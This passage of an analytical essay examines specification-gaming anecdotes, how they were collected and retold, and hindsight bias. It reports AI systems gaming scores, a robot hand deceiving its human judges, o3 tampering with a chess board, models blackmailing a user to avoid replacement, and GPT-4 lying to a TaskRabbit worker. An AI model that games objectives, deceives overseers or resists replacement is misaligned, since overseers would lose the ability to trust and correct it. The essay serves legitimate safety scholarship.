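One was a baiting trick in which the agent waited until an enemy called Coily was right beside it and then jumped off the pyramid. Coily followed and died, the agent collected points, and the cycle repeated. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the agent lost a life each time but earned enough points to regain it. Lehman and colleagues, a group that includes Chrabaszcz and Hutter, later wrote that the game didn't count the jump as a lost life and that the bug was already known. The Atari Compendium, an online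 collection of game quirks, supports the later account. It credits a player, Tom E. Swingle, with a nearly identical jump off the right side of the pyramid, and the researchers with a version on the left.

The other was a more puzzling bug. The agent finished the first level and then hopped about with no apparent plan. The platforms began to blink, but the game didn't advance to the next level, and the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. The previous record for a program had been around 24,000. The researchers did not know what caused the bug.

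A routine check would probably have missed the bug. The high scores came from one of three training runs, and the network from that run triggered the bug unreliably. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues replayed it 30 times from slightly different starting conditions, 22 of the games ended with a low score. Even with this network, someone who watched three replays would have had about a 40% chance of seeing nothing odd.

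Lehman and colleagues add that even the original developers had been unaware of the bug after decades of play, but note that those developers had made a different version of the game. In *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, the BBC reported that Warren Davis, who had worked on the arcade original, said the behaviour didn't look right, that he wasn't familiar with the home version's code, and that he doubted the arcade machine would do the same. Pixelated Arcade, a database of old games, credits the Atari version to a different programmer, Dave Hampton. Davis's surprise is therefore poor evidence about what Hampton knew or could have found.

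The BBC also said that no human player was believed to have discovered the tricks. That was wrong about the baiting trick, and some players disputed it for the blinking bug too. In a thread that mckafka99 (2018) started on AtariAge, an old-console forum, one member recalled triggering the glitch fairly often, though never consistently, by moving the joystick while the game was still adding up the end-of-level bonus. He usually died soon afterwards and didn't think he had noticed the extra points. In another thread, which +LS650 (2018) started, a player remembered seeing the same thing once on a real console. Both men wrote after news of the discovery, so hindsight may have affected their memories. If they remembered correctly, people had seen the glitch but had not recognised it as a way to score a million points.

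Several forum members suspected that the bug came from the emulator, the software that imitates the console. But within a month, a player reported reproducing the bug on his own console. To trigger it, he had to pause for a split second before his first move after completing the level. The Atari Compendium also records this condition.

The cause is still uncertain. In July 2020 a contributor to +LS650's thread suggested that Coily sometimes takes a double step at the end of a level and lands in a row below the pyramid that doesn't exist. The game would then keep writing his horizontal position into the neighbouring memory, which holds the countdown that ends the level, so the countdown would never reach zero. The contributor called this a theory and hadn't tested it. If it is right, the mistake is a common one, writing past the end of a list, but a tester would have had to finish the level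 with the player and Coily in exactly the right squares to see it.

It's also debatable whether this was specification gaming, because the researchers were comparing methods by game score and listed the discovery of such exploits among their paper's contributions.

### Cases that are hard to classify

Sims's creatures fell over instead of walking until he gave each of them time to settle before he began rewarding motion. Tall bodies used up their stored energy during that time, so they no longer gained anything by falling. Some of his swimming creatures twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

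The simulator used Euler's method, which advances time in short steps and treats the rate of change as constant within each step. This works well for slow movements, but errors build up for fast ones. The textbook example is a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, whose total energy should never change. If ω is the frequency of the bounce (in radians per unit of time) and h is the length of a step, Euler's method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. When ωh is 0.01, a hundred steps add only about 1% to the energy. When ωh is 0.5, ten steps multiply it by more than nine. Sims's simulator was more complicated than a spring, but his creatures also moved using energy created by errors from dividing time into steps.

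Numerical analysts knew of this weakness long before the 1990s, and programmers routinely test physics code by checking whether energy stays constant, so a sceptic can fairly call the twitching a known bug. But Sims had a sensible reason to accept the method, because it was accurate for the movements he expected. To see the danger, he would have had to realise that selection would favour the movements for which it was inaccurate.

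A 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin raises the question of whose error counts. Students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class ended the course by competing at five-in-a-row, a relative of tic-tac-toe, on an infinitely large board. Most submitted programs that searched through possible moves, but one submitted an evolved neural network that could express its moves over an enormous range of coordinates. The network won many games by opening with a move extremely far away. Its opponents' programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

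If the student's goal was to win the tournament, the network achieved it. Only someone who wanted to compare skill at five-in-a-row would call it gaming. The clearest implementation error was in the rival programs, which accepted any coordinates an opponent sent. A programmer who expected hostile input would have tested a very distant move and found the error, but the rivals had been preparing for classmates who wanted to get five in a row.

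*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a case with hardly any designer error. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one, scoring each candidate on a real reconfigurable chip. After 5,000 generations, the circuit did so perfectly. But according to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and depended on peculiarities of that one chip. When Thompson disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse. The design apparently used some subtle electromagnetic coupling between its parts, which a human designer would not have considered.

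Thompson had deliberately let evolution "explore beyond the scope of conventional design methods", so he expected something odd, although he could hardly have predicted this mechanism. Lehman and colleagues classify the circuit as a valid solution. Whether anyone overlooked anything depends on what the circuit was for. A manufacturer would see a problem, because a product has to work on more than one chip, and would discover it by testing the circuit on a second chip or in a warmer room.

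### A borrowed score and a human judge

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat race that later became a standard example. In the game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, not directly for progress around it. OpenAI's staff assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, and put the game into an internal benchmark. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

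Retellings have changed one detail that affects the diagnosis. Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting the targets, meaning an extra reward that guides a learner towards the real goal. In OpenAI's original account, the points were the game's own score. OpenAI's error was to adopt a score that the game's makers had designed for human players, who mostly want to finish a race anyway. A routine check would probably have helped, because anyone who lingered near the targets could have seen them reappear and worked out how many points circling earned. But someone who only compared the scores of people playing normally would have seen no problem with using the score as the reward.

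The post reports no fix. OpenAI suggested human feedback as one possible remedy and thought a very small amount might have stopped the boat from circling. Six months later, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented a system that learned from such feedback. A person sees two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the one closer to the goal. The system fits a reward function to these choices, trains the agent on it, and shows the person further clips where it is most uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports that people needed to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

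Training on human judgements removed one source of error, because nobody had to write a score by hand. OpenAI used about 900 judgements, which took less than an hour of a person's time, to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The flip was more elegant than the one its researchers got after spending two hours writing a reward function. But in another task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera instead, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The judges couldn't tell how far away things were, so OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate, and says this addressed the problem.

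A second camera would also have exposed the trick, which works like tourist photographs of people holding up the Leaning Tower of Pisa. Unlike the other cases, this one should worry people who trust inspection. Krcah caught his somersaulting poles by watching them, but the robot hand's score came from a person watching it, so the agent's training favoured whatever looked right to that person.

### The answers side by side

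| Case | What the designer overlooked | Would a routine check have exposed it? | Did anyone already know? | Did the first patch hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food and poison | Items alternated strictly | Yes: shuffle the order | Order effects were familiar | Yes |
| GenProg's empty list | Output must keep the original numbers | Yes: test a program that returns nothing | The standard definition covers it | Fixes worked "eventually" |
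| Feldt's aircraft brakes | Huge forces became zero | Yes: try extreme pressures | Overflow was familiar | Not reported |
| Ofria's organisms | Fixed test inputs, then behaviour that varied at random | Probably for the inputs, doubtful for the rest | Not reported | No, a later redesign did |
| Krcah's jumpers | Height is possible without jumping | Perhaps: topple a tower | Sims had seen creatures fall for speed | No |
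| Q\*bert's blinking bug | Uncertain, perhaps a memory error | Unlikely | Some players recalled a glitch | No patch reported |
| Sims's falling creatures | Falling is fast | Probably: drop a tall body | Not reported | Apparently |
| Sims's twitching creatures | Simulation errors grow with speed | Yes: check the energy | The method's weakness was familiar | Apparently |
| Five-in-a-row | Moves can be absurdly distant | Yes: try one | Not reported | No patch reported |
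| Thompson's circuit | Performance elsewhere, if that mattered | Yes: try a second chip | He had expected unconventional designs | No patch reported |
| Boat race | Circling pays more than finishing | Probably: linger by the targets | Not reported | No patch reported |
| Robot hand | One camera hides depth | Yes: add a second view | The illusion was familiar | Yes, as far as OpenAI reports |

The column on routine checks supports the sceptic's view, since only the blinking bug, Ofria's second loophole and perhaps Krcah's somersaults look hard to catch. However, almost every row needs a different check. Shuffling the data does nothing about overflow, and a test of energy conservation won't reveal an empty list. Each check is easy to run once we know which one is needed, but the designers would have had to choose it from a long list or run them all.

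Similarly, the column on prior knowledge shows that where someone already knew something, it was usually the general type of flaw, such as overflow or order effects. That would justify expecting some kind of trouble, but it doesn't show that a careful engineer would have named the loophole beforehand.

### What the patches show

Repairs often worked, which offers sceptics some comfort. Lehman and colleagues say that in all the GenProg cases, changing the score or forbidding certain behaviours "eventually" led to properly repaired programs, though they don't say how many attempts this took. They also describe a video game, NERO, in which evolving robots learned to wiggle up walls they were meant to walk around. A little-known bug in the commercial game engine allowed this. After the developers fixed it, the robots went around the walls.

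Other loopholes took more work to close. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, sank into the ground between steps, and drifted along as the simulator pushed them back out. To prevent this, Cheney's team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum size and adjusted the time steps.

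The patches that worked tended to remove whatever the exploit depended on. Randomizing the order of food and poison left no pattern to exploit, and Ofria's last fix measured copying in the population he cared about. The patches that failed tended to rule out only the behaviour the designer had just seen. Krcah excluded towers that stood still, and the carbon physicists excluded atoms in the same place. I would not rely heavily on this pattern, because there are few cases and it is easy to call a patch superficial after it has failed. Ofria's random inputs, for example, looked like a thorough repair until they failed too.

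A successful patch shows that the designers understood a fault after a run revealed it, not that they foresaw it. Three successful patches in a row therefore also mean that the designers missed something three times. Along the way, designers can get better at expecting trouble in general. Lehman and colleagues advise practitioners to look for exploits as an adversary would and to watch their simulated solutions regularly. They say that experienced researchers develop better intuitions but still sometimes get comical results when they start on a new simulation.

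Loopholes can remain even when a patch seems to have worked. Suppose that after a repair, an optimizer draws 100,000 candidates independently and none of them uses a loophole. We can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 33,000 candidates would use one. A longer search can still find loopholes that rare.

Every repair also began when somebody noticed something odd. Feldt's scores were implausibly good, Ofria's flat line started to rise, and Krcah's creatures looked ridiculous on screen. A loophole that raised the score by a believable 5% might have gone unnoticed, and then nobody would have patched or reported it. We therefore can't use the record of patches to estimate what fraction of loopholes designers catch.

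Within these limits, the record supports LeCun's view that designers can correct an objective when it goes wrong. Most of these failures wasted only a single run, and the researchers could change something and start again. But the rival students in Austin would have had to limit the size of the stored board before the match to keep their programs from crashing.

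## How the cases were collected and retold

Most of the cases in the table above became public because a researcher remembered a story, thought it worth telling and sent it to someone compiling a collection. Each step favours some cases over others, so the table is not a random sample. Retelling the stories also introduces errors.

### Two collections

The organizers of Lehman and colleagues' article sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists for researchers in digital evolution. From the 90 submissions they received, they compiled what they call a "greatest hits" collection of 32 anecdotes from the work of more than 50 researchers. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the article.

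The great advantage of this method is that the people telling the stories were there. The organizers also describe the collection as fact-checked. But the call rewarded good stories with coauthorship, and we can't calculate a failure rate from the 32 published cases and 90 submissions, because somebody had already judged each submission surprising. Some of the 32 don't involve loopholes and were included because an algorithm exceeded its designers' expectations by legitimate means.

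Victoria Krakovna keeps the other well-known collection, a public spreadsheet of specification gaming. She includes only clear hacks, not solutions that are merely surprising or mediocre. The list held 30 cases when she posted it in April 2018, and readers later contributed 20 more through an online form. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it by then. She gives most of the credit for finding and summarising the cases to the people whose lists she merged, including Lehman's group and Gwern Branwen.

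Krakovna thinks the list caught on partly because people enjoy reading about AI systems that cheat, and she concludes that safety outreach works better when it is fun. She is probably right about outreach, but this enjoyment also means that amusing cases are shared more widely than dull ones.

Because these lists draw on one another, a case that appears on three of them may still rest on a single report. The reports also vary in quality. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* lists many published experiments, but also three stories that the researcher Alex Irpan heard from colleagues and calls second-hand. Another entry comes from someone who posts as Custard Smingleigh. He said he rewarded a robot vacuum cleaner for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. The story is believable and later appeared on Krakovna's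 list, but readers cannot check it.

### What the collections leave out

The opposite bias is also strong, because most such results are never published, according to Lehman and colleagues. Researchers tend to see an exploited bug as a frustrating distraction, so they fix it, rerun the experiment and publish the version that worked. Surprise is also subjective, which makes it awkward to mention in a scientific paper. Unpublished stories survive only as jokes in research groups and comic relief in conference talks.

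Selection probably affects what kind of case we hear about as well as how many. A story that takes ten pages to explain is less likely to be submitted, chosen or repeated. The collected cases are therefore mostly loopholes that someone can explain in two or three sentences, and a fault explained that briefly tends to look obvious. This may make designers seem more careless than they were. But the organizers asked for surprises, which would favour loopholes that really were hard to foresee. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

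### Do fifty cases prove more than one?

Krakovna argues for looking at many cases together. When she shows people a single example, they often reply that the designer could simply have closed that loophole. She says that fifty loopholes seem much less obvious in hindsight than one can, and that people who see so many realize that closing them one at a time will not scale.

This is a good argument as a warning to future designers. Suppose a designer must rule out fifty loopholes and has a 95% chance of thinking of each one. If those chances are independent, her chance of thinking of all fifty is 0.95^50, or about 8%, even though each one is easy to think of.

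But the fifty cases come from different projects, and each team had to foresee only its own loophole. The people who trained the boat-racing agent, for example, did not have to foresee the stacked carbon atoms. Listing fifty failures together does not make any one of them harder to avoid, so the argument does not affect claim (b), that a careful engineer would have caught the error.

The number of cases also does not show that failures are common. Suppose 5,000 careful teams each specify a task, and 1% of them leave in a loophole that a competent reviewer would have caught. This produces fifty preventable cases, even though 99% of the teams made no such mistake. A sceptic could accept the whole list and still think that careful engineering nearly always works.

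That calculation assumes that every loophole is reported. If only one in ten is reported, the same fifty cases represent 500 loopholes, and 10% of the 5,000 teams had one. The table gives the share of projects with a loophole for several combinations, assuming at most one loophole per project.

| Projects | Every loophole reported | 1 in 10 reported | 1 in 100 reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
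| 50,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 500,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Fifty cases are compatible with every cell in the table. The denominator and the reporting rate are both unknown, and the answer varies by a factor of 10,000 across even this fairly modest table. A longer list would not help much. The list grew from 30 cases to 50 because people kept submitting examples, and they might have done so because loopholes became more common, more people were training agents, or the list had become popular.

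Some of the fifty cases also repeat the same mistake. In 1998, two researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for approaching a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and the rider learned to go in circles. OpenAI's boat also circled, as did a simulated self-driving car rewarded for speed. Other programs avoided losing by not continuing the game. One paused Tetris forever, and another, playing Pokémon, did not press the button to continue after a lost battle.

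A short checklist would arguably catch many of these cases, with questions such as whether the score rewards going round in circles or whether the program can avoid losing by stopping. The information needed for such a checklist already existed when OpenAI reported the boat case, since the bicycle experiment was by then eighteen years old, but a capable team still chose a score that rewarded circling.

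### The case against anecdotes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the fullest criticism of anecdotes in this area. It criticizes research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that conflict with what people want, and compares that research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

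The most famous evidence from that period came from a chimpanzee named Washoe, who signed "water bird" on seeing a swan for the first time. Researchers wrote down the signs that impressed them, without working out how often such apt combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's celebrated sixteen-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Funders withdrew after Terrace published his results.

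Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in research on scheming. They argue that much of the discussion relies on striking examples picked from many outputs, and that later authors cite tentative findings as firm ones. They recommend that researchers report how often and under what circumstances a behaviour occurred, and use statistical models to estimate whether it would happen again.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that specification gaming happens. They describe a large literature on it and give it as one reason to take scheming seriously, so it would be wrong to cite them as debunking the cases in these collections. But their advice applies to those cases too. In one experiment they discuss, language models played chess against a much stronger program, and some tried to rewrite the position on the board. OpenAI's o3 tried this in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%. A single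 transcript of cheating from either model would make an equally good story, but it wouldn't show how often the model cheats. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim about o3, but object that the experimenters also counted some unexpected moves as hacks when the model may just have played badly.

They expect the objection that one example is enough for anyone worried about the worst case. They answer with a tennis player who calls her opponent's good serve out. She may have cheated or made a mistake, and to tell which, we need to know whether she does it repeatedly. This argument works well against a claim about what a model tends to do, but less well against a claim about a specification. If one evolved arrangement of carbon atoms gets an absurdly good score, the energy model is faulty, and anyone who has the model can confirm this by entering the same coordinates. We would need repeated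 runs to measure how often a search finds the fault, but not to show that it exists.

Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic, who worked on several of the criticised papers, welcomed the criticism and agreed that claims about how likely a behaviour is need proper controls. But he defended anecdotes as existence proofs, because one failure is enough to refute the claim that a model always behaves as its developers intend.

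Others were divided over the criticisms. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional user, says that they apply more selectively than a quick reading suggests. He adds that researchers need quick exploratory work as well as careful experiments because the systems change fast. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, says that finding a prompt that produces a behaviour is not enough, because safety depends on how likely the behaviour is and what makes it more likely.

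Selection can also happen inside an experiment, as it did in the blackmail study. Its lead author, Aengus Lynch, told Transformer that when a model found a harmless way out, such as e-mailing the chief executive, his team added a line to the scenario to rule it out, and repeated this until the harmful option was the best one left. Lynch points out that the model could still have accepted being replaced. The result therefore shows something about what a model can do under pressure, but how often it blackmails depends heavily on how the team built the scenario.

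Hubinger's distinction is useful for claim (b). The claim could mean that a careful engineer would have caught *every* error, or only that a careful engineer would *usually* have caught the error. One well-documented exception would refute the first version, and a reasonable candidate is Charles Ofria's second loophole, in which organisms slipped past his test by performing tasks at random. Exceptions that people collected because they were striking cannot refute the second version.

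### The network that detected the weather

Unlike selection, retelling can change the individual stories or produce stories about events that never happened. In the best-known example, the US Army supposedly wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. In a common version, researchers train the network on half of 200 photographs and it classifies the other half perfectly, but it does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries new photographs. Someone then notices that the photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and those without tanks on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

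Branwen collected more than twenty versions of the tank story and found no report from anyone who had worked on such a project. The versions contradict each other. In some, the tanks appear on sunny days and the empty woods on cloudy ones. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that two rolls of film had been developed differently, and that the researchers discovered this within hours. In a textbook by Blay Whitby, the shadows fall at different angles because the army used the range in the morning and the photographer came back for the empty scenes after lunch. A lecture at Rice University set the story in the 1991 Gulf War, with unmanned tanks that held their fire in bright sun and shot wildly in haze.

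The earliest trace of the tank story is a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, in a 2013 e-mail, recalled raising at a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier. A speaker had described a network that could detect tanks in a picture. Fredkin said that the picture with tanks had obviously been taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had checked this.

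Real research of this kind took place at the time. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall worked on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963, and published a paper in 1964. Kanal wrote in 1991 that the method had worked well enough that the Army agency funding it classified the final reports. The agency then gave the promised funding to a group with a rival technology.

Kanal and Randall's system probably could not have made the legend's mistake, at least in its simplest form. Their group processed each image with the Laplacian, an operation that compares every point with its neighbours. One simple version multiplies a point's brightness by four and subtracts the brightness of the four points around it. If the point's brightness is 120 and each neighbour's is 100, the result is 480 − 400 = 80. If the whole photograph becomes 30 units brighter, the result is 600 − 520,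 which is still 80. The group noted in its 1962 report that the operation removes the absolute scale of brightness.

The Laplacian does not remove everything that depends on the weather. Sunshine also casts shadows, whose edges it would preserve. Branwen adds that the photographs seem to have been taken in similar light, which would have prevented this problem too, although he finds parts of the technical description hard to follow.

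He inferred the steps that connect these facts. He supposes that the talk Fredkin heard was by Kanal and Randall, that someone in the audience repeated Fredkin's question, and that the possible flaw became an actual one in later tellings. With the reports classified and the project over, nobody published a correction. This is plausible, but one detail fits badly. Fredkin remembered a trained "random net", whereas Kanal said his group had designed its network in layers and calculated the weights statistically, without iterative training. Fredkin may have misremembered after fifty years, or he may have heard someone else.

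The story reached a wide audience through the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI. In a 1992 article with his brother Stuart, he introduced it as "the legend of one of connectionism's first applications", connectionism being the approach to AI that uses neural networks. Jeff Kaufman pointed out in *Detecting Tanks* (2015) that Dreyfus's 1992 book has almost the same passage without the words "the legend of". We can't be sure which wording Dreyfus wrote first, but anyone who read only the book would have taken the story for fact.

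Kaufman gave several reasons for doubt. He thought we should be suspicious of a story that lets us feel superior to the experts of the day, who knew their field. Many people would have worked on such a project, yet nobody had come forward to say what actually happened. He also assumed that the project would have taken place only five to ten years before Dreyfus wrote about it, but corrected this in 2017 after a reader found Kanal and Randall's paper.

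This evidence doesn't rule out that some network made the mistake, since the Army classified the reports and Kanal was not a neutral judge of his own system. But people have retold the story for half a century without producing a witness to the failure.

### A deliberate mistake and an imaginary drone

A similar story concerns a network that learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow in the background. As Branwen notes, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues wrote in the original 2016 paper that they had trained the bad classifier on purpose, but writers have retold the story as an accident that happened to careless researchers. Ribeiro's team had developed a tool that shows which parts of an image a classifier relies on, and they wanted to know whether it would help people notice a fault. After seeing the tool's explanations, almost all the participants identified snow as the problem and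 trusted the classifier much less.

The US Air Force drone story spread much faster. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the service's head of AI testing, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator sometimes refused permission to fire, which lost the drone points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised this, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world reported the simulation as a real test. The Air Force denied running any such test, and Hamilton said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

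The drone story probably seemed so credible because it has the same structure as several true ones: a badly chosen score, an absurd solution and a patch that fails. Hamilton added that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. He may be right, but an imagined outcome is evidence only of what its author expected.

### How much help did GPT-4 have?

OpenAI's March 2023 report on the risks of its language model GPT-4 described an episode that drew wide attention. The model had used TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get a worker's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment. Boing Boing's *gpt 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) listed these events as steps the model took, beginning with its message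 to the worker.

The Alignment Research Center, the non-profit that ran the test, later published its own account, *The TaskRabbit example*, with a partly redacted transcript. People had done a good deal of the work in the test.

| Contribution | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The plan to hire a person to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service | Researchers, in the prompt |
| A TaskRabbit login, the false name "Mary Brown" and a debit card with $250 | Researchers, in the prompt |
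| Typing and clicking in the browser | A researcher, on the model's commands |
| The job description, the offer of $20 and the messages to the worker | GPT-4 |
| The idea of asking the worker to solve a further CAPTCHA | A researcher |
| The decision to hide that it was a robot, and the excuse | GPT-4, as far as the transcript shows |

When the site showed another CAPTCHA, GPT-4 first proposed to delegate it to another copy of itself, which would not have worked. The researcher deleted this and added a reminder that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. GPT-4 lied to the worker later, in the conversation that followed from this hint. The lie did not get it past the CAPTCHA. The puzzle had expired by the time GPT-4 submitted the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the run.

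Summerfield and colleagues rightly complain that retellings leave out the suggestion to use TaskRabbit and the help with browsing. They also write that the transcript is not public, although the Center has released one without the exact prompts. Futurism, unlike most outlets, overstated the human role by reporting that the prompt had told GPT-4 not to reveal that it was a robot. In the transcript, those words are part of the model's own reasoning. The confusion may come from OpenAI's statement that the model, "when prompted to reason out loud", reasoned that it should make up an excuse.

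*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* argues that a fair researcher would have ended the run and tried another when the model forgot that it could not solve CAPTCHAs. The Center says it wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models, so it let people help the model past obstacles that seemed trivial. That was a sensible way to answer its question, but we cannot tell from this episode how often GPT-4 would have lied if left alone.

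The modest finding that remains is that in one run, with a lot of help, the model told a lie nobody had dictated. But the researchers had already given it a false human name, Mary, which the worker knew it by, so the setup involved some pretence before the model lied.

### A real version of the tank story

Branwen quotes the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich's account of making the mistake in the tank story himself. Dietterich was training a classifier to recognise 54 classes of insects from photographs. The specimens were in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by class, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol in patterns that differed from day to day, so each class of insect had its own bubble pattern.

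The classifier did surprisingly well. The researchers then made a saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that most affect the result, and found that the classifier relied on the bubbles rather than the insects. In the terms used here, the specification was accuracy on these photographs, and the bubbles were the loophole.

An ordinary held-out test might easily have missed this. If the researchers had set aside a random fifth of the photographs, each class would still have had the same bubbles in the test as in training, and a classifier that had learned nothing about insects could have scored well. To expose the fault, they would have needed to set aside all the photographs from particular days or photograph some specimens again. In a competition to identify fish, the organizers' separate test set revealed that a classifier had learned to recognise the boats where the pictures were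 taken.

Unlike the tank story, Dietterich's account has a named researcher, a specific cause and a method of discovery. It partly supports the sceptic, because randomizing the order of the photographs is standard practice and would have prevented the problem. Dietterich himself said that one should always randomize, even without knowing what one is controlling for. But he also called the error "the oldest mistake in the book (even if it was apocryphal)". Although he was an expert and knew the tank story, he did not recognise the danger in a student working through boxes.

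### What a false story takes away

The general claim that optimizers exploit gaps in specifications would lose almost no support if we removed the tanks, the wolves and the drone from the record. It rests on cases such as the stacked carbon atoms and the insect photographs, where the people responsible described what happened, so a false story about another case isn't a reason to reject it.

The false stories mislead us more about how loopholes are found. In the usual tank story, the system passes the researchers' own tests, and the flaw is discovered only after they have handed the system over. In the drone story, it is discovered when the operator dies. By contrast, Dietterich's team found the bubbles themselves, and most of the recorded evolutionary exploits wasted a laboratory run. Yann LeCun and his critics disagree about whether designers will notice problems in time, and anyone who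 formed an opinion on that question from the famous stories would have been misled.

Branwen worries instead that the tank story makes neural networks look like toys that fail in obvious and amusing ways, when modern systems often work well in practice and their failures can be hard to diagnose. He also considers biased data less dangerous than a wrong reward, because a system that keeps operating will run into its own mistakes and produce new examples to learn from.

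The corrected stories also support the sceptic's case better than the legends did. If Fredkin's memory is right, a member of the audience named a specific loophole as soon as he heard about the system. If the system was Kanal and Randall's, its designers had already taken steps against that loophole. Ribeiro's team built the snow classifier to see whether people could find the flaw, and they could. Someone even thought of the drone's attack on its operator in advance. These are examples of foresight that people retold as failures of foresight. They are too few to show that foresight usually works, and Fredkin may well have been wrong about the photographs. A reviewer who suggests enough loopholes will sometimes name a real one, so we would also need to know how many suggestions were false alarms.

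## Hindsight bias and the claim that a careful engineer would have known

Hindsight bias, which psychologists have been measuring since the 1970s, could lead us to accept claim (b), that a careful engineer would have known, even when it is wrong. Most people who read about a loophole learn how it worked before they have thought about the specification. Once they know that the carbon atoms stacked up on one point, they can easily see the fault in the energy model, and they naturally conclude that a careful engineer would have seen it too.

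### Fischhoff's experiments

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review of the research, describes two ways of measuring the bias. In one, people estimate the probability of an event beforehand and try to recall their estimate afterwards. In the other, two groups estimate the same probability, but only one group knows what happened and has to ignore it.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Baruch Fischhoff gave separate groups of students about 150 words on a real but obscure event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some facts favoured each side. The Gurkhas, for example, were brave and fought on ground that suited them, but numbered only about 12,000. The students then divided 100% probability among four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read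 only the passage. The other four also read a final sentence that gave the outcome, which was different for each group and therefore false for three of them.

Students who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students who mistakenly believed the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who weren't told the outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, people gave an outcome a higher probability when they thought it had occurred, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

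The false endings show that the students weren't just working out what had really happened. They found support in the passage for whatever ending they were given, and the ending changed which facts they thought mattered. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read of a British victory rated it 5.78, while those who read of a Gurkha victory rated it 4.11. Similarly, when we read about the carbon search, knowing the ending may draw our attention to the model's output at zero distance, which beforehand was only one of many things to check.

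In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated its probability 9.2 points higher than people who hadn't been told. In a third, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed probabilities for it 8.7 points higher than those who had not. This experiment is the closest of the three to judging a designer, because the students had to judge what somebody else could have foreseen.

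### How large is the bias?

Fischhoff also expressed his first result in odds, and found that reporting an outcome roughly doubled them. Halving the odds is therefore a crude correction for hindsight. Suppose a reader who knows the loophole thinks there was a 90% chance that a careful engineer would have caught it. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and halving them gives 4.5 to 1, or about 82%. A reader who starts at 60% ends at about 43%. The correction makes little difference to a confident judgement, but it can change a moderate one from "probably" to "probably not".

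With this correction, the clearest failures in the record still look avoidable. Shuffling the food and poison was standard practice, so halving the odds that a careful engineer would have caught the problem does little to excuse the omission. The case that the boat race failure was avoidable is weaker, because a routine check would only "probably" have exposed it. However, the correction comes from students who read about wars and therapy patients. The effect on the odds ranged from a factor of 1.2 to 3.5 and was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely.

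Attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. According to FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online record of replications, Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment in 2021 with 890 people and found an average effect of d = 0.60. Here, d is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. If the answers follow a bell curve, at an effect of this size the average person who knows the ending gives a higher answer than about 73% of those who don't.

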